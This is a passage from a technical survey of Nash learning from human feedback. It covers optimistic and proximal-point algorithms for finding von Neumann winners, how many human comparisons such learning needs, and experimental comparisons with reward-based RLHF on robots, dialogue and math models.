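A simpler method is to jump straight to the best penalised response to the current policy. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* rejects this greedy method as unstable. In the three-route example with a uniform reference policy, the error shrinks about eightfold per round at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the policy circles outwards again. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that the greedy method converges geometrically when the pairwise scores are close enough to a reward difference. Otherwise, each step also needs a penalty for moving away from the current policy,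 which must be larger the further the scores are from a reward difference.

### Optimism and occupancy measures

A no-regret algorithm guards against any rival, including one that changes unpredictably. In self-play the rival is the learner itself, which changes only a little each round, so its next policy is fairly easy to predict. *Optimistic* algorithms use this. They take the latest payoffs, add the latest change in them, and respond to the result as a forecast of the next payoffs:

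forecast = 2 × (payoffs in round t) − (payoffs in round t − 1)

In the three-route example, the scores of X, Y and Z were 0.133, −0.067 and −0.067 in the first round and are 0.124, −0.103 and −0.048 in the second. The forecast is therefore 0.115, −0.140 and −0.030. The KL divergence from the equilibrium is 0.092 before the update. The plain update would raise it to 0.097, whereas the optimistic update lowers it to 0.088. Near the equilibrium, with η = 1, each plain update increases the divergence by about 4% and each optimistic update reduces it by about 4%.

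Wu and colleagues compare a plain and an optimistic algorithm for games with a verdict at every step. The plain one, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), runs exponential weights in every state, and the value difference lemma turns the regrets in individual states into regret for the whole game. Its average policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium after

16H⁴ · log(1/π_min) / ε²

updates. This assumes exact values for every action and a starting policy that gives every action a probability of at least π_min. A factor of H² comes from adding up H verdicts instead of using only one.

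The optimistic version, OMPO, works on occupancy measures. Let g_t(s, a) be the average payoff of action a in state s over all the states and actions where the rival might be. OMPO chooses the occupancy measure d that maximises

η · ⟨d, 2g_t − g_{t−1}⟩ − D(d, d_t)

subject to the flow constraints, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and D is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence. After the last round, OMPO averages the occupancy measures and converts the result into a policy.

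Wu and colleagues use occupancy measures because the rival is hidden, whereas earlier optimistic methods for Markov games assume that both players see a shared state. Occupancies also simplify forecasting, because the payoff is bilinear and g_t depends only on the rival's occupancies. An action's long-term value, by contrast, also depends on the learner's own later actions.

OMPO needs at most 10H · log(1/d_min)/(ηε) updates, where d_min is the smallest occupancy under the starting policy and η has a fixed upper limit. Wu and colleagues describe this as order H/ε. But in a conversation, every state contains the whole history, so the number of final states and actions grows exponentially with H. This makes log(1/d_min) grow at least in proportion to H, so the bound is of order H²/ε.

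OMPO's bound is still a large improvement over MPO's. With ten steps, ten equally likely actions in each state and no random transitions, the MPO bound guarantees a total error of at most 0.1 over all ten steps after about 37 million updates, and the OMPO bound guarantees it after about 33,000. Like SPO, OMPO needs only one learner, because both players would make identical updates.

Optimism can also solve small games while a model is in use. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the model produces N replies to a prompt, and the method looks for an equilibrium only among those replies. It uses each round's payoffs twice, first to update a base policy and then to predict the next round's payoffs when choosing the policy it plays next. Solving the game by linear programming takes time that grows as N^3.5. The self-play method needs about (2 log N + 1/2)/e simple updates, where e bounds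 the error from using estimated preferences. For 100 replies and e = 0.05, that is 195 updates.

### Convergence without a lasting penalty

SPO and OMPO aim for the unpenalised equilibrium, but their guarantees are for average policies. Nash-MD and MTPO have guarantees for the last policy, but they converge to the penalised equilibrium, which some rival policy can beat. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) guarantees that the last policy converges to the unpenalised equilibrium. It solves a series of penalised games, using each solution as the reference policy for the next game.

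This is a version of the *proximal-point method*. In terms of the preference probability, exponential weights and the proximal-point method differ in a single subscript:

- exponential weights: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · M[y, π_t])
- proximal point: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · M[y, π_{t+1}])

where η in the second line is 1/β. The proximal-point policy responds to where the rival will be after the update, so it moves inwards instead of outwards. The cost is that π_{t+1} appears on both sides, and finding it means solving a whole penalised game. In the three-route example, starting from a uniform reference policy with β = 0.1, the first four rounds give:

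| Round | X | Y | Z | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 42.8% | 13.3% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 37.4% | 12.0% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 32.7% | 13.3% | 54.0% | 51.0% |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but the KL divergence roughly halves every round. The penalty can stay at the same strength because it now only limits the size of each step.

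Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an exact von Neumann winner, but give no rate. For the penalised game inside each round, they prove that each update of mirror descent with a constant step size multiplies the KL divergence by at most 1 − ηβ/2. At β = 0.1 and the largest step size the theorem allows, the first game in the table needs at most about 400 updates to bring the divergence below 0.001. The Nash-MD bound for the same accuracy was 800,000 updates. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference between the methods may be much smaller.

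They also test several algorithms on three replies that beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. Exponential weights diverges even with exact payoffs. When they repeat DPO on fresh comparisons, it jumps between policies that each give a single reply almost every time. INPO settles on a policy other than the von Neumann winner, while COMAL reaches the winner.

The proof for COMAL requires a von Neumann winner that gives some probability to every reply the starting model can produce. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same full-support condition in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They prove that under optimistic exponential weights without a penalty, the last policy's KL divergence from an equilibrium shrinks exponentially after a burn-in period. Earlier work had proved this only for games with a single equilibrium,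 with constants that could be exponentially worse.

Full support is a strong condition, because if the equilibrium uses every reply, then every reply must win exactly half the time against it. The three routes satisfy this. But a language model can also produce gibberish, which loses to almost any sensible answer, so an equilibrium is very unlikely to tie with it. The condition also fails whenever one reply beats all the others, although plain exponential weights with small enough steps still converges in that case.

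The full-support condition also depends on the number of options. An antisymmetric table for four routes usually has rank 4, and then no mixture ties with all four. A game with an even number of options can therefore meet the condition only by coincidence.

Even where the condition holds, the burn-in can be long. Chen and colleagues' bound grows with the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In the three-route example p is 1/6, so this factor alone is about 47,000. They believe their bounds are loose. They also cite a result that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly for a broad class of algorithms, including theirs, even with two actions per player.

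*Extragradient* methods get a similar effect by taking a trial step. The learner makes an ordinary update, measures the payoffs against the resulting policy, and then returns to its starting point and applies those payoffs there. From the uniform policy in the three-route example, one plain update with η = 1 raises the KL divergence from 0.087 to 0.092. An extragradient update lowers it to 0.083, but needs two sets of payoffs. Chen and colleagues compare this approach with others by the number of updates needed to reach a gap of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors:

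| Method | Updates | Policy with the guarantee | One gradient step per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/δ² | Average | Yes |
| SPPO, a method based on exponential weights | 1/δ² | Average | No |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 1/δ² | Last | No |
| ONPO, an optimistic method | 1/δ | Average | No |
| Extragradient Preference Optimization | 1/δ | Last | Yes |
| Optimistic exponential weights | log(1/δ), after burn-in | Last | Yes |

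A method marked "No" in the final column has to solve a smaller optimisation problem at each update, and the compute it needs in practice depends on how accurately the developer solves that problem.

### More than two players

Self-play extends easily to several players if raters still compare replies in pairs. Suppose each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. When the others all run π_t, a policy π has an average win rate of M[π, π_t], the same as against a single opponent. The regret proof for a single learner therefore still applies, and the von Neumann winner is still an equilibrium.

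It's different if a rater picks a favourite from three replies. Each player's payoff then depends on the joint behaviour of two rivals, and averaging each rival's policy separately loses the correlation between them. For example, if both rivals play X in odd rounds and Z in even rounds, they never produce one X and one Z in the same round, but two independent copies of their average policy would do so half the time.

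In such games, no-regret learning guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over the players' joint choices in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed policy beforehand. The distribution may rely on coordination between the players, which isn't possible when a single policy is deployed.

### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these proofs assume exact updates, which a neural network can only approximate. The neural version of Nash-MD approximates its mixture policy by interpolating between the two networks' outputs before they become probabilities. Shani and colleagues drop the term that keeps each MTPO policy close to the previous one, and hope the penalty for moving away from the reference policy provides enough stability. Wu and colleagues replace the rescaling constant in MPO, which is impractical to compute, with the value that would leave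 the policy unchanged after a tie.

Approximation errors can prevent convergence. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, none of the three methods that solve an inner problem converged when they took only ten optimisation steps on each inner problem.

Most of the proofs also treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. A neural network shares parameters across replies, so raising the probability of one reply changes the probabilities of others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes progress by proving a high-probability last-iterate guarantee for an online version of IPO with parameterised policies. Its learner and opponent change at the same rate, which makes the analysis harder than it would be with a slowly changing opponent.

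Finally, the guarantees apply to the preference model, not to the people it represents. If every probability in the model is within δ of the truth, a policy with exploitability e in the model has a true exploitability of at most e + δ. But this bound requires the model to be accurate for every reply a rival might give, including replies unlike any that people have compared. Munos and colleagues use a KL penalty partly because the model may be more accurate for replies that resemble the reference policy's. COMAL and unpenalised optimistic methods can move far from those replies, so they need a preference model that is accurate over a much wider range.

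## How much data the comparison game needs

The bounds in the previous section count policy updates, and most of them assume that the learner knows every win rate exactly. A developer who starts with no data must also collect episodes and comparisons. An *episode* is one run of a policy through the process, and a *comparison* is one person's choice between two trajectories. Estimating a single win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 comparisons, so an algorithm with few updates can still need many comparisons.

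### When only the final state matters

For preferences that depend only on the final states, Wang and colleagues use the method described earlier, in which each player runs an algorithm for adversarial MDPs with the other player as the adversary. Each round uses one episode per player and one comparison of the two final states, which gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. A player's expected reward for reaching final state s is therefore the average of M[s, s′] over the final states s′ that the other player might reach in that round. Neither player knows this reward function or the transition probabilities.

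After K rounds, the learner outputs a policy drawn at random from the K that the first algorithm proposed. This takes 2K episodes and K comparisons. The learner never has to estimate a win rate, because the result of a single comparison, used as the reward, equals the win rate on average. If 70% of people prefer s to s′, the expected reward is 0.7.

The method needs preferences that depend only on final states because the guarantees for adversarial MDPs cover only rival policies without memory. With such preferences, some policy without memory does as well as any policy with memory, so the guarantees extend to all rival policies.

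Theorem 11 turns regret into a number of rounds. If each algorithm's regret after K rounds is at most bK^(1−c) with high probability, then

K = (4b/ε)^(1/c)

rounds give an ε-approximate von Neumann winner. Adding the two players' regrets gives a factor of 2. It doubles again because the guarantee for two different average policies has to become one for a single policy playing itself.

For a small MDP, an existing algorithm has regret of order √(|S|²|A|H³K), so b is √(|S|²|A|H³) and c is 1/2. The number of rounds is therefore of order

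|S|²|A|H³ / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, limiting the best rival to 55% (ε = 0.1 on their scale) takes 100 million rounds, before the constant of 16 from the theorem. This is an upper bound, and real problems may need far fewer.

The theorem also covers some processes with too many states to list, if the transitions are linear in d known features. The bound is then of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or 10²⁸ for ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.1. Nobody could collect that much data, though Wang and colleagues can call this efficient because the bound is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε.

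The output is a mixture of K policies. To get a single policy for a small MDP, the developer can run the mixture for more episodes and record how often it takes each action in each state. This at most doubles the error and requires no human comparisons. The lemma requires about |S||A|/ε² extra episodes, although the last step of its proof seems to require H² times as many.

### When the whole trajectory matters

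For preferences about whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use the algorithm they adapted from partially observable Markov games, which is called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The developer starts with a set of candidate transition rules and a set of candidate preference functions. A *model* is one of each. The algorithm keeps every model that is consistent with the data and acts on the most favourable one:

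1. Over all remaining models, find the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate.
2. Over all remaining models, find the rival that could do best against that policy.
3. Run both policies, ask a person to compare the trajectories, and collect further episodes to learn the transitions.
4. Discard the models that make the data much less probable than the best model does.

After the last round, the output is again a random choice among the policies from step 1.

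In an ordinary MDP, the most favourable model is the one with the highest predicted reward. Choosing the most favourable model has very little effect here, because every candidate model gives the comparison game a value of one half if all the candidate preference functions are symmetric. Step 1 can therefore use the von Neumann winner of any remaining model, and the exploration comes from step 2.

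If the rival from step 2 wins only 51% of the time even in the model that suits it best, then no rival can do better than 51% in reality, because the true model is among those remaining. If the rival wins 70% in its best model, that model and the one behind the current policy give different win rates for this match-up, since no rival wins more than half the time in the latter. Further comparisons will eventually rule out at least one of the two models.

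Theorem 12 bounds the remaining error by the sum of the errors from learning the transitions and the preferences. For many kinds of process, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many times a model that fits all past data can still mispredict new data. The theorem assumes that the true transition rule and the true preference function are among the candidates, and that a model that predicted earlier trajectories well can't keep mispredicting new ones.

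This bound is useless if the preference function is unrestricted. With ten actions available at each of ten steps, there are ten billion action sequences and about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of sequences, and the learner can predict any pair wrongly even after seeing comparisons of all the others. A developer therefore needs a more structured class of preference functions, such as the bilinear model.

Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues had already shown in *Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) how to find a von Neumann winner from a limited amount of data. Wang and colleagues point out that this algorithm is computationally inefficient in general, even for small MDPs. Their reduction to adversarial MDPs is efficient for small and linear MDPs, but only when preferences depend on final states. When preferences depend on whole trajectories, their algorithm has to search over all policies and all remaining models in every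 round, and they don't claim it is efficient. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both papers' methods among those that are hard to run on large language models.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Many developers have a dataset of comparisons and can't collect more. If a reward function explains the preferences, data about one good policy can be enough. A cautious learner gives each policy the lowest value consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest such value. It may undervalue policies that the data barely cover, but it will still find a policy about as good as the well-covered one.

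This reasoning fails in a game, because a policy's quality depends on its worst match-up. The data must cover the target policy's match-ups against every rival, including those nobody would want to deploy. This condition is called *unilateral coverage*, because one player keeps to the equilibrium policy while the other may do anything. It comes from Cui and Du's (2022) work on zero-sum Markov games.

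In the three-route example, suppose the dataset contains unlimited comparisons of X with Y and of X with Z, but none of Y with Z. The von Neumann winner then depends on the missing number:

| People who prefer Y to Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% (the true figure) | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 100% | 56% | 11% | 33% |

A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry reward can predict the missing comparison between Y and Z from the other two. Z beats X at odds of 1.5 to 1 and X beats Y at odds of 4 to 1, so the model predicts that Z beats Y at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This prediction is wrong, because Y actually beats Z 70% of the time. The policy always chooses Z, which would be the right answer despite the incomplete data if the Bradley-Terry model were correct.

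Without a reward, the safest choice is the policy with the best worst-case result across all rivals and all possible values of the missing percentage. This policy chooses X with probability 5/9 and Z with probability 4/9. No rival can beat it more than 55.6% of the time, whatever people think of Y and Z. Collecting more comparisons of the same two pairs can't improve this guarantee.

Unilateral coverage sometimes requires data on only some of the pairs. If one of ten routes beats all the others, the data only need to cover its nine match-ups, not all 45. The three-route equilibrium uses every route, so the data must cover all three pairs.

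Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a guarantee of this kind for the game with a KL penalty. Their method fits a preference function, keeps all candidates that make similar predictions on the dataset, and picks the policy with the best worst case. With n comparisons and |P| candidates, the gap between its worst-case payoff and the equilibrium's is at most

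4 · √(2 log(|P|/δ) · C/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient C compares two errors that a candidate could make. One is its error in predicting the equilibrium policy's result against the worst rival, and the other is its error on the dataset. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 takes about 54,000 × C comparisons.

With no penalty and every preference table as a candidate, C for the three routes is about 1.1 if the comparisons are spread equally over the pairs, about 25 if only 1% of them are between Y and Z, and infinite if none are.

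Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have a small C for language models. They cite an RLHF run in which replies from the trained policy were, on average, more than exp(25), or about 70 billion, times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy. They also measured a KL divergence of about 456 between the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. These figures show that the policies produce very different text, but C depends on errors in predicting preferences, not on the probabilities of replies. If preferences depend on a few features that the dataset covers well, C can be small even when the dataset doesn't contain the exact replies.

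### Choosing which replies to compare

A developer who can collect new comparisons during training can choose replies that fill gaps in the existing data. In each batch of Ye and colleagues' method, a main policy plays the equilibrium of the fitted preference function, and a second policy, the *enhancer*, produces replies for which the preference against the main policy's replies is most uncertain. People compare the two policies' replies, and the developer refits the preference function.

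If the eluder coefficient (a relative of the eluder dimension) stays at d, about 2d batches are enough for at least one main policy to come within ε of the equilibrium's payoff. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/ε². With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million candidates, that means 20 batches of about 740,000 comparisons each. The developer must then work out which of the 20 policies comes that close. The theorem also assumes that the developer can compute the exact equilibrium for any preference function, so the count excludes the policy updates described in the previous section.

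Simpler methods compare only replies from the current policy. Nan and colleagues prove that this can fail badly for INPO, the iterative method described earlier. They construct a game in which INPO stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, unless it uses more than roughly δ · exp(1/(4β))/4 samples in total. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million samples.

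A weak penalty lets the equilibrium use replies that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose the reference policy produces one reply with probability exp(−25), and people always prefer that reply to any other. At β = 0.01, the equilibrium produces it almost every time, but a learner that starts from the reference policy would need about 70 billion samples to see it once. This example is a worst case. Nan and colleagues use β = 0.0025 in their experiments, for which the threshold is above 10⁴¹ samples, and INPO still improves on its starting model.

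Their alternative, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds an explorer policy. The explorer samples replies on which the current policy and another candidate policy still disagree, relative to how much the existing data restrict that disagreement. A second addition keeps each new policy close to the previous one. ENPO's regret grows as √T over T rounds and does not grow exponentially in 1/β. Unlike the method of Ye and colleagues, ENPO doesn't fit a preference model or need an exact equilibrium in each round.

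However, the T in √T is the number of rounds, and each round of ENPO needs more comparisons than the last. In round t, it estimates the win rate of each of the roughly t² replies collected so far, using t comparisons for each, or about t³ in total. The first 100 rounds together take about 26 million comparisons. Halving the average error takes four times as many rounds, but about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimise the batch size.

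### Faster rates from the penalty

The KL penalty can also make learning faster. Without it, an error of size e in the preference estimates can reduce the policy's performance by an amount proportional to e, but with it the reduction is at most of order e²/β, because the penalty makes the best response change smoothly when the preferences change. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the reduction shrinks as 1/(βn). A second algorithm from Nan and colleagues, Bonus-Explorer ENPO, uses this to achieve a total regret of order (log T)/β, multiplied by the complexity of the preference class. However, it has to compute an exact equilibrium in every round, which ENPO was designed to avoid.

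Lee and colleagues prove that the squared error doesn't depend on the KL divergence in particular. Any *strongly convex* penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, has the same effect. In their greedy method for bilinear preferences, one player uses the equilibrium of the current estimate while the other follows a fixed exploration policy. Ignoring constants and properties of the link function, the regret is at most the smaller of

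(1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min and d² · √T · log T / √C_min

where d is the number of features and 1/β measures how weak the penalty is. C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the least-covered direction in feature space, and the theorem assumes that it is positive. Nan and colleagues class this result with those that depend exponentially on 1/β, but the bound above is only linear in it. The coverage assumption removes the exponential term.

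Having more features raises the number of comparisons needed, because C_min can't exceed 1/d. With 100 features and the best possible coverage, the √T bound guarantees an average error below one half only after at least 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons. Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores first and then commits to one policy. When the preference matrix has rank 2r, its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², which has no explicit power of d but still depends on d through C_min. The theorem also requires T to be at least of order dr/C_min⁴, which with 100 features and rank 2 is again at least 10¹⁰.

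### Protecting against errors in the preference model

A developer with limited data can instead train a policy that tolerates errors in the preference estimates. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, consider all preference tables within KL distance ρ of the estimated one. They maximise the policy's win rate against the worst-case combination of rival and table, as in the calculation for the missing Y-Z comparisons.

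Their algorithm's error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates to the policies and the table, but they give no bound on the number of human comparisons needed. The data affect the choice of ρ, which they suggest a developer could make large enough for the set to contain every statistically plausible table. With 100 comparisons of each pair of routes and a ρ of about 0.04, the set would include the true table 95% of the time.

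A single distance lets the worst-case table change a pair with 10,000 comparisons as much as a pair with none. The candidate set of Ye and colleagues handles uneven data better because it restricts each prediction more tightly when more data supports it.

The robustness guarantee of Ahmed and colleagues also includes an error of at least ρ/(4β) that more updates can't remove, unless a further assumption holds. At ρ = 0.04 and β = 0.1, the error is at least 0.1. At ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the values in one of their experiments, it is at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Ahmed and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover that experiment.

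### Are general preferences harder to learn than rewards?

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing reinforcement learning methods can handle preferences "with small or no extra costs". For small MDPs, their bounds are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| | Reward with a known link | General preferences over final states |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | H³\|S\|\|A\| / ε² | H³\|S\|²\|A\| / ε² |
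| Comparisons | H²\|S\|²\|A\|² / (α²ε²) | H³\|S\|²\|A\| / ε² |
| Meaning of ε | Loss in expected total reward | Twice the exploitability |

Here α is again the smallest slope of the link function, and the reward column assumes that people compare single state-action pairs. General preferences need |S| times as many episodes, although this may be due more to the available algorithms than to the problem itself. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and reward gaps of at most 1, the bound on comparisons is about 26 times as large for rewards as for general preferences. The two columns measure success differently and upper bounds can be loose, so this doesn't mean that general preferences are easier to learn.

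The claim is therefore reasonable for a small process where the learner can collect new data and people care only about the final state. It is false for a fixed dataset, where two papers cited by Nan and colleagues prove a separation between general preferences and a single reward. The missing Y-Z comparisons show why. If people care about whole trajectories, the claim holds only when the true preference function belongs to a restricted class that the learner has enough computing power to search.

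Rewards also have a large advantage when the process is complicated but people's values are simple. Suppose a process has 10,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, and the reward is a weighted sum of five known features. The preference-to-reward interface uses human comparisons only when the remaining candidate rewards disagree, and it needs on the order of 65,000/ε² of them. The method for general preferences requires a comparison in every round, and its bound is 10¹²/ε². Some of this difference comes from the method, because a learner could explore the transitions without any comparisons and could use the same five features to model general preferences.

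## What experiments have found

The theory shows that a learner can find a von Neumann winner, but it does not show whether people would prefer the result to a policy trained on a reward. The main experiments on this question replace human raters with a program or a language model, and most of them train models that were small for their time.

### Tests with built-in cycles

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO, their self-play method, on a choice between three options. The raters were split into three groups that each cared about only one pair of options, and their combined preferences formed a cycle. As in the three-route example, a simple formula gives the von Neumann winner, so the researchers could measure how close each method came to it.

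Each method ran for 50 million steps. Over the whole run, SPO chose the options in almost exactly the same proportions as the von Neumann winner, for a range of group sizes. The rival method fitted a Bradley-Terry reward, refitted it every 16 policy updates and trained the policy to maximise it. This policy usually ended up choosing a single option nearly every time. With less frequent refits and less encouragement to explore, it settled on an arbitrary option even sooner. With more frequent refits, training became unstable.

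The second test uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. Each trajectory loses to those that end slightly further round a circle about the centre, so every direction loses to another. Ending further from the centre also helps, up to 10 units. Nobody can compute the exact winner, but by symmetry it should spread its end points evenly around the circle. Over tens of millions of steps, the robot's end point swept around a circle with a radius of about 10. The even spread therefore comes from averaging over training, as the theory predicts, and a policy from any one moment may strongly favour one direction.

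This second result is less rigorous than the first. In the printed code for the Ant preference, when two trajectories both pass the distance threshold, each wins the distance comparison against the other. The proof for SPO requires payoffs that sum to a constant, and in this case they don't.

### Robot control with a hidden reward

Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on simulated robots whose standard tasks come with a reward. The learner never saw this reward, but a program used it to decide which of two trajectories was better. SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-based method, even though these preferences are transitive, which should favor the reward-based method.

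When the program instead gave the wrong answer at random some of the time, SPO did about as well as the reward-based method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Fitting a reward averages out such errors, whereas SPO trains the policy on them directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that fitting a preference model during training might close the gap.

The last test uses the goal mentioned earlier, which limits the reward the robot may earn in the final quarter of a trajectory. If the limit is r_max, a robot that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most 4 × r_max. To earn more, it must collect reward faster early on and more slowly in the final quarter. SPO consistently exceeded 4 × r_max, while the reward-based method often had difficulty doing so.

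This result is evidence only against rewards that add up a score for each state and action. The fitted reward was of this kind, so it couldn't express a limit on the final quarter. A reward that scored the complete trajectory could have expressed it, because the goal creates no cycle of preferences.

### Conversations with and without a reward

Lang and colleagues tested their multi-turn method, MTPO, on two kinds of conversation. In one, Education Dialogue, one language model plays a teacher and another plays a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations for both models to imitate, and compared pairs of conversations following a written description of good teaching. The researchers used these comparisons to fit both a Bradley-Terry reward and a general preference model. They then trained one teacher on each, with almost the same algorithm.

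| Judge | RLHF beats imitation alone | MTPO-τ beats imitation alone | MTPO-τ beats RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | 78.8% | 90.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Ultra, teacher with 770 million parameters | 83.6% | 91.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, teacher with 3 billion parameters | 89.9% | 95.9% | 86.1% |

Here "RLHF" is the version that uses judgments of complete conversations, and MTPO-τ is the mixture-policy variant of MTPO. Plain MTPO beat RLHF 56.7% of the time with Flan-T5 XL as the judge.

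When raters compared single turns instead, the order reversed. RLHF beat Nash-MD, which uses a general preference model, 62.8% of the time with one way of collecting the comparisons and 56.8% with another. Lang and colleagues suspect that the models fitted to single-turn comparisons were inaccurate, and that Nash-MD moved further from the reference policy because it was optimizing for their errors.

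The second kind of conversation, Car Dealer, has a reward: the price at which the dealer sells the car. The preferences come from this price through the Bradley-Terry model, so they can't contain cycles. The average prices over five runs were:

| Source of feedback | Reward-based method | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the sale price | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| A model fitted to preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

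The 95% margins are 0.2 or 0.3. With direct feedback, MTPO did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, although it used only preferences. With fitted models, it did much better than RLHF, even though the Bradley-Terry assumption was exactly true. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. But MTPO also did better with its fitted model than with the true preferences it approximates, so the quality of the feedback can't explain every difference in the table.

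Lang and colleagues trained T5 models, which were several years old in 2024 and are far weaker than current language models. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Verdicts at every step

Wu and colleagues began with ten random gridworlds, small enough to compute every payoff exactly. Their optimistic method, OMPO, reached very low exploitability after about 100 updates, while the plain method, MPO, needed about 2,000. This supports the theory of optimistic updates, but it doesn't test the general preference model against a reward function, because both methods use that model.

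They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model from 2023, on multi-turn conversations. PairRM, a small pretrained model that compares two texts, supplied the preferences. GPT-4o mini rated the responses from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench-101, a test with 13 kinds of conversational task. Before this training, the model averaged 6.223.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.361 | 6.327 | 5.391 |
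| Step-DPO | 6.433 | 6.553 | 6.442 |
| SPPO | 6.475 | 6.541 | 6.577 |
| MPO | 6.630 | 6.735 | 6.733 |
| OMPO | same as MPO | 6.736 | 6.776 |

Every method sampled new conversations from its latest policy in each round. DPO and Step-DPO assume a Bradley-Terry reward, while SPPO, MPO and OMPO train on win rates. DPO and SPPO use verdicts on complete conversations, and the other three use a verdict on each turn.

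Wu and colleagues also ran one round of MPO with verdicts on complete conversations, which makes it possible to separate the two differences:

| First-round average | Complete conversations | Each turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry loss (DPO, Step-DPO)** | 6.361 | 6.433 |
| **Win-rate loss (MPO)** | 6.459 | 6.630 |

Changing the loss adds 0.10 or 0.20 points, and judging each turn adds 0.07 or 0.17. These gains are small, and the averages have no error margins. DPO also uses less information than the win-rate loss. It uses only which of two conversations won, while the win-rate loss also includes how often each one beat the other samples.

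DPO's scores fell on all 13 tasks in the third round. The largest drop was on tasks where the first turn gives an instruction and later turns supply the text to apply it to. The untrained model scored 7.141 on these, and DPO scored 6.483, 6.206 and 4.521 in its three rounds. This collapse doesn't look like a failure to handle cyclic preferences, since Step-DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and didn't collapse. OMPO ended slightly below the untrained model on mathematical reasoning, at 4.312 against 4.455, which the averages don't show.

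For mathematics itself, Wu and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and measured the percentage of correct answers on two standard tests, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems):

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 85.6 | 55.4 |
| Step-DPO, with GPT-4 locating the first wrong step | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| Step-DPO, with a preference model | 87.5 | 56.2 |
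| MPO | 87.3 | 57.9 |
| OMPO | 87.8 | 57.9 |

With the same preference model, OMPO scores 0.3 points higher than Step-DPO on GSM8K, which is four questions in the usual test set of 1,319, and 1.7 points higher on MATH. It doesn't beat, on MATH, the version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4. But OMPO needed only a model that compares two answers, which is easier than finding the mistake in one.

Verdicts on intermediate steps helped in conversations but made almost no difference in mathematics, where they had looked most promising. MPO scored 87.3 on GSM8K with either intermediate or final verdicts, and on MATH it scored 57.2 with intermediate verdicts and 57.3 with final ones. Wu and colleagues explain that consecutive questions in MT-Bench-101 are often unrelated, so later turns only add noise to the verdict on an earlier one, while the final state of a mathematical argument contains the answer.

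### Later tests

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* compares a reward-based method (RLOO), Nash-MD and its own Leader and Follower policies. All of them start from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The preference model comes from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each number is the win rate of the row against the column:

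| | Untrained | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RLOO** | 59.3% | | | |
| **Nash-MD** | 72.1% | 60.7% | | |
| **Leader** | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| **Follower** | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

Nash-MD's lead over RLOO is the most relevant result here, but the comparison favours Nash-MD. The experiment used the same preference model to provide feedback for Nash-MD's training, decide the winners, and select each method's best settings, from nine combinations for RLOO and 45 for Nash-MD.

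Seeing a first answer explains only part of the Follower's lead, because the other models gained little or nothing from seeing one. When Nash-MD tried to improve its own answers, the new versions won 49.3% of the time, and RLOO's won 40.3%.

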